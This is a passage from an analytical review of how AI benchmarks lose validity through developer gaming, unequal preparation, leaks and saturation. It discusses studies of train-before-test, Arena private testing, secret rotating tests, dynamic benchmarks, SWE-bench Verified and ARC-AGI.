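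No evidence supports the assumption that developers know how good their rivals' models are, and Chen and colleagues list uncertainty about competitors among the additions for future work. Neither their model nor that of Raman and colleagues allows a developer to divide its budget between gaming and real improvement. A benchmark might have an equilibrium in which developers do both, and neither model shows how well the ranking would then match quality.

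Nobody has measured how much a higher place is worth, although Chen and colleagues' condition depends on it. Raman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from OpenRouter's usage records. Models within 150 rating points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the text the service processed, so a model does not need to be first to find users. The effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is the number of equally popular developers that would give the same concentration.

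If users spread out over more developers, moving up one place probably attracts fewer users than before. That would make gaming less attractive, but the narrower gaps between models would make it easier, and the data do not show which effect is larger. OpenRouter's data also cover only part of the market and do not include the publicity and investment that a developer may get for coming first.

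## Whether rankings survive when scores inflate

People who say benchmarks decay usually point to score levels, as in the comparison of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Defenders of benchmarks can accept that scores inflate and reply that only the ranking of the models has to hold. A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which is better, and if preparation added ten points to both scores, their order would not change.

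In the benchmark example, the score is x = q + w·a, where a is a developer's ease of gaming. The average of a adds the same amount to every score, so it raises the whole leaderboard without changing the order, even if it doubles every year. A worse model can overtake a better one only because developers differ in a, and the variance v measures how much they differ.

Order is also sturdier than the share of variance explained. If q and a are normally distributed, the chance that the scores put two randomly chosen models in the right order is

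½ + arcsin(r)/π, with r = 1/√(1 + w²v).

At w = 1, the chance that the score orders a pair of models correctly is 90% for v = 0.1, 75% for v = 1 and 65% for v = 4. The chance is still 75% at v = 1 even though the score explains only half of the variance in quality. If the developers of better models are also better at gaming, the ranking can stay correct however much gaming varies. If a = 0.5q plus a constant, the score at w = 1 is 1.5q plus that constant, and the ranking is perfect.

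The defence therefore holds only if developers prepare about equally or the best models are also the best prepared. Image recognition seems to have met this condition. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites the 2019 replication of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues, among other studies, as evidence that rankings transfer to new data surprisingly well even though scores are fragile. One likely reason is that ImageNet came with its own training images, so most competitors trained on the same data. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose their own training data and often keep it secret.

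### Older and newer models after the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested how much this freedom matters. Training on the test task, which they do not regard as misconduct, includes mixing question-and-answer material into the general training text, rewriting that text to resemble test questions, and choosing between data sources by checking which raises benchmark scores. Developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023.

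They used 56 base models, which have had general training on text (pretraining) but no later tuning into assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For each benchmark, they fitted

score = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' average advantage at equal computing.

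The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems, and refitted the equation. They also gave some of the older models an artificial advantage by fine-tuning them on this data, and compared them with untouched copies. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | Gap as tested | Gap after equal preparation |
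|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised and untouched older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practised and untouched older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

After equal preparation, none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the preparation, as one would expect if newer models had already received some.

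Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised the answers. Evaluators usually run the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag without showing the model the answer options, and check which option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this form, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers showed the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the options from MMLU cut their lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

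Unequal preparation affected the ranking of models as well as their scores. At equal compute, the Qwen 1.5 family appeared better than Llama 2, and all the models in the older Pythia family scored at the level of guessing, so MMLU could not rank them against one another. After all three families were given the same practice, they followed nearly the same curve. If models had all trained on the test task to the same degree, the practice would inflate their scores without harming the ranking. When old models are compared with new ones, however, it widens the gap, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that it had made recent progress per unit of compute look about six times as large as it was.

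The experiment with practised copies shows that shared training can remove an advantage that came from training. It doesn't establish that a real advantage would survive, because the same training might give a weak model abilities that a strong one already had. However, models with more compute still scored higher after the shared training, and the equation fitted the adjusted scores even better than the original ones. Pretraining compute is also only one basis for comparing models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar amounts of pretraining compute, but the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

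### Agreement between benchmarks

If unequal preparation disturbs rankings, equal preparation should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying train-before-test to 61 models on 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models, and compared the resulting rankings with those of the untuned models.

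Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After the shared training, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means agreement on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Before the training, they had agreed hardly more than benchmarks on unrelated subjects did.

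If all disagreement in the benchmark example came from differences in preparation that are independent from one benchmark to the next, and the distributions were normal, a tau of 0.52 would correspond roughly to w²v = 0.37 and a tau of 0.76 to w²v = 0.08. Shared training would then have removed about four fifths of the harmful variance and raised the share of the variance in quality that one score explains from 73% to 93%. But some disagreement arises because benchmarks test different abilities, so these figures probably overstate the original harm.

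Rankings could also agree for a bad reason, such as all of them reflecting how well a model responds to fine-tuning. To check this, Zhang and colleagues collected text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study, and measured how well each model predicted it (its perplexity) before the shared fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models had before the shared training. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

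The choice of models probably makes the result look better than it would be at the top of a leaderboard. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it is easy to rank a large model above a tiny one. If the same harmful variance of 0.08 affected models whose quality had only a quarter of the standard deviation, the same formula would give a tau of about 0.30. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in over 20% of the models, and this exclusion may favour the method a little.

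Outsiders often cannot apply the method to the models that matter most, because some companies do not easily allow fine-tuning, and many newer benchmarks have no training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept that the adjusted ranking compares what models could achieve after adaptation, so someone who plans to use a model as it comes still needs the ordinary score.

### Preparation without a training set

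When a benchmark has no training set, evaluators must find practice material elsewhere, and their choice can determine the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Even an official training set may match the test poorly. MMLU's training set consists largely of reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

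Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for good answers, and it needs only one solved example:

1. The model practises on the solved example until it has learned what form an answer should take.
2. The model answers the benchmark's questions 32 times each, and the reward goes to answers that match the most common one. The evaluator never reveals the correct answers.

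Using a different solved example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Evaluators may object to models practising on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost equal.

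The majority vote can fail badly if a model starts without the solved example. On a benchmark of clinical cases, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. The method also does not suit programming tasks, where correct programs can look different.

Wang and Heckel then compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but this lead almost vanished after the shared practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. But the shared practice includes hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may instead teach the original model the skills that the tuned versions had learned earlier. The good results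 on unseen questions fit either explanation. One group of models, trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead, so the shared practice does not erase every difference.

### Private testing on Arena

Arena ranks models by people's votes, but the competitors do not all get the same preparation. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions examined 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the contest data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. The paper discloses that some of the researchers had a stake in the results because Cohere also competes on Arena.

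LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that testing many variants gains a developer very little. According to its analysis, a developer who tests 50 variants gains about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new users vote. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A rating based on 3,000 votes between equal models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would on average be about 14 points too high.

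Even a gain of 11 points can change the ranking when models are close. Hays and colleagues reported that the top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place. At that spacing, an 11-point gain would move a model up nearly four places until new votes removed the gain.

New votes remove luck, but a developer still gains an advantage by choosing among variants that really differ. A developer with 27 variants can find out which style of answer voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models, and it is one to the extent that voters prefer better answers. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first replies on social media did not address incentives. He argued that Arena encourages companies to game it if they can submit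 dozens of models and publish only the winner's score.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says that it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, which implies three to five each for those two. Even by LMArena's own account, then, providers tested very unequal numbers of models under the same rules, which increases v.

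The evidence on data is weaker. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so LMArena fairly objects that the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a model answer questions of the same kind.

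*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every variant's score and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Either rule would reduce the spread. The plans in LMArena's reply included neither. LMArena would state openly that everyone may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This second change addresses luck, but providers could still choose among their variants.

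### How many tasks a developer needs for first place

Kendall's tau gives every pair of models equal weight, although developers care most about the top of the ranking. Swapping the first two of 61 models changes only one of 1,830 pairs and leaves tau at 0.999. Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the smallest number of tasks on which a developer would have to train a given model to put it in first place.

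Whether rankings survive inflated scores depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks. Suppose a model averages 60% over the 57 subjects of MMLU and the leader averages 70%. The model is 570 points behind in total. Raising its score on a subject from 30% to 100% gains 70 points, so nine such subjects are enough to take the lead. Mean win rate instead averages, over all tasks, the share of other models that a model beats. A perfect score on a task then counts no more than a narrow first place, so the developer has to improve on many more tasks to take the lead.

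The team applied this to 22 models on MMLU and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model needed.

| How the benchmark combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

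The leader by average score needed no MMLU subjects to be first, and two of the other 21 models could be first with five or fewer. By mean win rate, none of the other 21 could be first with five or fewer.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that training on a task brings a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere, and that rivals do not respond. Real attempts would probably require training on more tasks, since the Garlic models that Godey and colleagues trained on test sets had only a modest lead. But the assumptions affect all the methods of combining tasks, so the advantage of the mean win rate is probably real. Its drawback is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, an evaluation project that had used mean win rates, switched to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

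Combining many tasks best protects the ranking of models when developers have to prepare for each task separately. The experiments with lettered options suggest that they often don't have to. Practice with multiple-choice questions helps on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag alike, so an average over the three would retain most of the unfair advantage.

### Whether equal preparation is another target

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and it later became common. The researchers conclude that evaluators should likewise adjust for preparation instead of trying to prevent it. But allowing altitude training did not give every runner access to it, just as open access to private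 testing on Arena did not lead every developer to test 27 variants. Train-before-test goes further than allowing preparation, because the evaluator provides it.

The score after shared training would be a deep parameter in Lucas's sense if it stayed the same when leaderboards began to reward it. The existing evidence cannot show this, because the developers of all these models expected evaluators to test them without further training and so had no reason to prepare for it. In Lucas's notation, the studies estimate θ(λ₀), and a leaderboard that adopted train-before-test would introduce λ₁.

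Developers already have ways to respond. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting pretraining text that resembles benchmark questions. One program converts the questions and a sample of documents into lists of numbers that represent their content, then scores each document by how close it is to the questions. A second program is trained to predict these scores and then scores the whole collection, which may contain billions of documents. A developer can then keep the documents with the highest predicted scores. This selection affects all of a model's pretraining, and brief fine-tuning of a rival model may not make up for the difference.

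Suppose e units of preparation add ln(1 + e) to a model's score, and two equally good models have had 1 and 9 units. The better-prepared model leads by 1.6. If the evaluator gives both another 90 units, the lead falls to 0.08. But if the better-prepared model's developer had responded to the new rule with 900 units instead of 9, the lead after the shared training would be 2.4, larger than under the old rule. Shared training equalises models only if it is large compared with what developers do on their own. The experiment with practised copies tested only an advantage smaller than the shared training that followed.

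So developers will probably target the adjusted score too, though diminishing returns mean that raising it takes more effort, as in the equilibrium model of Chen and colleagues. Shared training should preserve the order of models that differ clearly in quality, as long as developers' own preparation stays modest. It is less likely to preserve the order of nearly equal models at the top, where the rewards for extra preparation are greatest.

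Evaluators could make the shared training harder to prepare for by keeping the practice data secret until the test. But Wang and Heckel found that the result can depend heavily on the choice of data, so secrecy would reduce gaming but add luck. Evaluators could reduce the luck by averaging results over several secret datasets, but they would have to train every model several times.

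## Whether replacing benchmarks can keep measurement steady

Evaluators can use shared training and secret practice data to keep an old benchmark in use, or they can retire it and publish another. If they replace benchmarks often enough, readers might stay equally well informed for decades even though no single benchmark lasts.

In the benchmark example, decay means that v, the variance in ease of gaming, keeps rising. If readers adjust gradually, the share of the variance in quality that the score explains settles at 1/2 when v is 4, 1/3 when it is 18, 1/4 when it is 48 and 1/5 when it is 100. Suppose v rises to the next of these values each year a benchmark is in use. The table shows the share explained under three policies.

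| Year | Never replaced | Replaced every two years, v starts again at 4 | Replaced every two years, each new benchmark starts one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 14% | 33% | 20% |

In the middle column, each benchmark gets worse, but the series as a whole holds steady, with readers' information rising and falling around an average of 42%. In the last column, developers keep some of the skill they gained on the previous benchmark, so replacement only slows the decay.

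Whether the series stays steady therefore depends on how large v is when each new benchmark appears. Some carry-over is likely, because practice with lettered multiple-choice questions helped models on several benchmarks at once and will also help them on a new benchmark in the same format.

### Saturation

A long list of retired benchmarks does not by itself show that v is rising, because better models can also exhaust a benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 widely used text benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart. It adds that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task can be considered solved. In that case the score still measures what the models can do, even though it no longer reliably ranks the best ones.

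A benchmark gets worse at separating models as their scores approach 100%. Suppose one model's odds of answering a question correctly are twice another's, and both take a test of 200 questions. If the weaker model gets 50% right, the stronger one gets 67%, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. If the weaker model gets 98% right, the stronger one gets 99%, a gap of only 0.8 standard errors. The difference in ability, measured by the odds, is the same in both cases. To detect it as reliably in the second case, an evaluator would need nearly 18 times as many questions, or harder ones.

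More questions would not undo gaming, though the two problems can look identical on a leaderboard.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) model benchmark saturation in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models. Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, add no information. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones, until those are solved too. They cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its introduction.

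### Secret tests that keep changing

New questions help against leaks, but developers can still prepare for the kinds of task that a benchmark contains and neglect everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter to society, but knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. In this game, work on a task always produces real ability at it, so scores aren't inflated, but the model may be good at only a narrow range of tasks.

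Truong and colleagues first prove that, for any fixed, published set of tasks that leaves something out, there are cases in which the model that scores best is not the best one for society. They construct such a case by adding one omitted task that matters a great deal and requires a different model. In practice, the omitted tasks may need much the same skills as the published ones, in which case a fixed set does little harm.

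The proposed remedy is to pick the test at random and keep it secret beforehand. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up.

For example, suppose coding and legal work matter equally but the evaluator has only coding tasks. A developer divides one unit of effort between the two, and its model's score on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator publishes the test, the developer puts all its effort into coding, and the model averages 0.5 across the two kinds of work. If the test is secret and the developer thinks a legal task is as likely as a coding task, it splits its effort evenly and the model averages 0.71. If it thinks the chance of a legal task is 30%, the model averages 0.66.

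The evaluator in this example has no legal tasks, so the developer's work on legal tasks never raises its score. The arrangement depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test, and each round of results gives the developer a chance to discover its mistake.

A single secret task also gives a very noisy score. Using k tasks divides the variance of the score by about k, but it reveals k tasks in each round. Truong and colleagues prove that the misalignment after t rounds, which is the amount by which the developer's model falls short of the best one for society, is at most

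4B·kt/(kt + |F|).

Here |F| is the number of existing tasks, and B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The result assumes that the developer knows of every task and starts with beliefs that match each task's importance.

With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the formula limits misalignment to 0.36B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds the limit is above B, and since misalignment can never exceed B, the formula no longer restricts it. With 32 tasks revealed per round, this happens after five rounds.

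This upper limit shows that the harm is small at first, but not that it grows. Truong and colleagues nevertheless write that misalignment approaches 4B. A developer who has learned everything about a test will neglect only what the test doesn't measure, so the final loss depends on how narrow the evaluator's tasks are.

Fresh tasks from the same source do not prevent this, because the developer learns about the source itself. The evaluator has to broaden the source. In the game with correction, the evaluator finds one gap in each round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. The evaluator is more likely to find larger gaps, as would happen if users complained about failures that the test had not predicted. The original bias is then multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, so at ρ = 0.1 it falls to a tenth of its size in 22 rounds.

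A floor remains because each correction covers only part of what is missing. According to the main text, the floor also disappears when corrections are rare, but the proof in the appendix gives a floor that does not depend on ρ.

Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on eight underlying skills. They then simulated a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, the ones that require only four of the skills.

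With a published test, the developer's model stayed well short of the best one however many tasks the evaluator used. With a secret test, it came close if the developer knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks. Over 200 rounds without correction, misalignment kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction (ρ = 0.1 or 0.2), misalignment rose and then fell.

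The simulation supports the theory's general pattern, but the misalignment it produced was small. Misalignment stayed below about 0.006 in the repeated game, whereas the benefit to society in the one-round game varied between roughly 0.3 and 0.5. The skills in the simulation come from real test results, but the developer's behaviour is an assumption. A formula for the best number of tasks per round was only a rough guide. It gave 12 where the simulation's optimum was 34, and 10 where the optimum was 3, though in the first case a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

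Truong and colleagues conclude that the worst policy is to publish every task and update rarely, and that many benchmarks do this by default. The evaluation project HELM added about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping tests secret makes them harder for outsiders to check.

### Collecting the cases that models get wrong

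Another way to renew a benchmark is to build the next version from the failures of current models. Annotators search for cases that the best model gets wrong and add them to the data, developers train new models on the expanded data, and the search begins again. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies how long this process continues to produce better models. It assumes that developers can always reduce the error on the current data to a share ε, but not to zero, and that annotators find all the remaining errors. Each new dataset consists of the original cases and the errors of every earlier model, in equal parts.

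The first three rounds bring a large gain:

1. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of the original cases.
2. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's errors. Its error on the whole is at most ε, so its error on that half is at most 2ε. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the original cases.
3. The third model's data has three parts, and it is wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε² with the first model's errors and 6ε² with the second's.

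A majority vote of the three models fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens in at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong in at most 0.11% of cases.

After that, progress can stop. By the time the data has 20 parts, a new model with an overall error of 1% may be wrong on a fifth of any one part, so it can misclassify examples that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any choice of weights, there are problems on which the error stays at ε²/8 or more.

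The researchers also simulated the process with CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In both simulations the error levelled off above zero, even though they had kept only cases that an existing model classified correctly. A nested design, which combines the results of several such sequences, can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of data collection instead of three.

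Faulty labels make things worse. Suppose 2% of all cases have random yes-or-no labels. Any model will disagree with about half of these labels, or 1% of all cases. If a good model is also wrong on another 0.5%, two thirds of its apparent failures are labeling mistakes, so annotators who collect its failures will mostly collect those. Shirali and colleagues prove that if random labels are more common than ε, they soon make up a substantial share of the data.

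The theory measures success by the quality of the resulting models, not by how much readers can learn from scores. But its point about labels applies to any benchmark, even one that never changes. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still get wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern closely. OpenAI checked 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, and found flaws in 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The top systems were already near 80%, which left little room for a better system to score higher.

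Most of the problems that looked hardest on SWE-bench Verified were defective. This also counts against part of Esposito and Zhang's argument, their expectation that the remaining information in an ageing benchmark lies in its hardest questions.

Several factors affected scores on this benchmark, and only some of them count as decay. AI systems did get better at programming. Faulty tests limited how far scores could rise, but the number of faulty tests did not grow. Leaked solutions probably raised scores, whether or not any developer trained on them deliberately. Such leaks make scores less informative, and the problem can get worse as more copies of the solutions reach the web.

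SWE-bench Pro gave the leading systems room to improve again. But its tasks are harder, so measuring how much of the old score came from leaks or gaming would require new problems only as hard as the old ones.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, a research group that tests AI models, is harder still. It requires a model to reproduce a program without access to the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of these programs would take an engineer without AI weeks to months. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks. This is good evidence of real gains, because memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified would be of little use on MirrorCode. However, some of the programs' source code may have been in the training data.

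### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI allows a clearer comparison of old and new tests, because the same models have been tested on both. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version. The same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces static puzzles with interactive environments. That was the highest score among leading models in the first edition of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, from March 2026. A revision in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%.

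At that point neither test did much to show which leading model was better, because one was too easy for them and the other too hard. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to cover the range in between. ARC-AGI-3 became informative within months. On 24 July ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% on it for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 97.5% on the first version. On 3 September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

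Faulty items probably explain little of this record, because people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. Leaks are also less likely than with SWE-bench Verified, since ARC Prize reports scores on environments that it does not publish. But a company that runs its model on its own servers during the test could in principle record the model's inputs, and each further test would reveal more of these environments, as in the game of Truong and colleagues.

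Preparation for the task is harder to rule out, because developers can build their own interactive games and train models on them. This training may make a model better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, or only better at small games, and its ARC-AGI-3 score would rise in both cases.

The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it use context-management features that OpenAI had designed, which help a model keep track of a long task. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% from its standard software as the fair comparison between developers. The extra 37 points are a real gain for customers if the features help with long tasks of all kinds, but gaming if they help only on this benchmark. Testing the same features on unrelated long tasks would show whether the gain is real.

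ARC-AGI-3 could still separate the best models in September when they ran with the standard software, but with OpenAI's features it was already saturated six months after its release. This fast a rise in scores is strong evidence of how often evaluators will need a new test, but it does not show that v was larger on ARC-AGI-3 than on its predecessors.

### What renewal costs

Replacement on this schedule is expensive. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) includes a hypothetical estimate for a coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks. If each task takes an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour, it costs $15,000, and the whole benchmark costs $15 million. At that price, replacing the benchmark every 18 months would cost $10 million a year, and replacing it every six months would cost $30 million a year. A leading AI company can easily afford this, unlike a university group.

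Harder tasks also cost more to run. Many older programming benchmarks limit a model to between $1 and $10 of computing per task. According to Epoch AI, a single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. At that price, running ten models once on each of 20 such tasks would cost $520,000. Evaluators with a fixed budget will have to use fewer tasks or fewer attempts, and either makes the scores noisier.

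Esposito and Zhang describe the race between wear and renewal with a simple equation. Let B_t be the validity of a benchmark in year t, where the noise in its scores has a variance proportional to 1/B_t². Then

B_{t+1} = (1 − δ)·B_t + A,

where δ is the share of validity that a year of progress, leaks and gaming destroys, and A is the validity that new questions add. If δ and A stay the same, B settles at A/δ.

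If δ is 0.5 and A is 1, validity (B) falls from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25 and levels off at 2. If quality and the noise at B = 1 both have a variance of 1, and the scores have no other error, the scores end up explaining 80% of the variance in quality. If new questions then become twice as expensive and the budget stays the same, A falls to 0.5, B settles at 1, and the share explained falls to 50%. That share reaches zero only if renewal keeps shrinking towards zero or wear keeps speeding up relative to renewal.

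Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing benchmarks to keep rising, and at an increasing rate, because they think only a few experts can write questions that the best models fail and training more takes years. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. More than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was 28 percentage points higher for people who did the hardest quarter of tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience.

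This shows that difficult evaluation work pays more, but it compares tasks rather than years, so it does not show that the price rises as models improve. Premiums of this size are also small compared with the other costs of a benchmark. Esposito and Zhang's paper appears on the website of micro1, which lists Esposito as its chief economist and gains if people believe that expert judgment is scarce.

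Hard questions may not require rare experts, either. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, yet the best models scored below 1% when it was released. Much of MirrorCode's difficulty comes from existing programs. A task can be hard for AI without being hard for its author, though evaluators may find fewer such tasks as models improve.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues more persuasively that producers invest too little in good benchmarks. A good benchmark benefits every buyer, researcher and regulator who reads its scores, but its producer captures only part of that benefit. For example, if the benefit to society rises with the square root of the producer's spending, a producer who captures half of the benefit will spend only a quarter of what would be best for society.

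AI companies have a stronger reason to pay, but they also gain from a benchmark that favours their own models. They can bring this about without changing any scores, by influencing which abilities the benchmark covers or when its managers retire it. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public or quasi-public funding, managers independent of the companies, and openness about methods instead of live questions. They assume in their model that these policies help, so the model does not test them. The recommendations are consistent with Truong and colleagues' result that revealing tasks more slowly gives an evaluator more time to fix gaps.

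Replacing benchmarks may also become easier. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two staff members discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the building of benchmarks. Evaluators who use a model to write questions should probably not use those questions to compare it with rival models. The two staff members also discuss a benchmark of unsolved mathematical research problems. Developers cannot train on the answers because none exist yet, and a solution is worth having even if the benchmark stops being a useful measure.

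Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests using contests and reviews in which people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. The olympiad produces new problems every year whether or not any AI takes part, so AI evaluators get them with almost no extra work. But it sets only six problems a year, and several models can easily end up with the same score.
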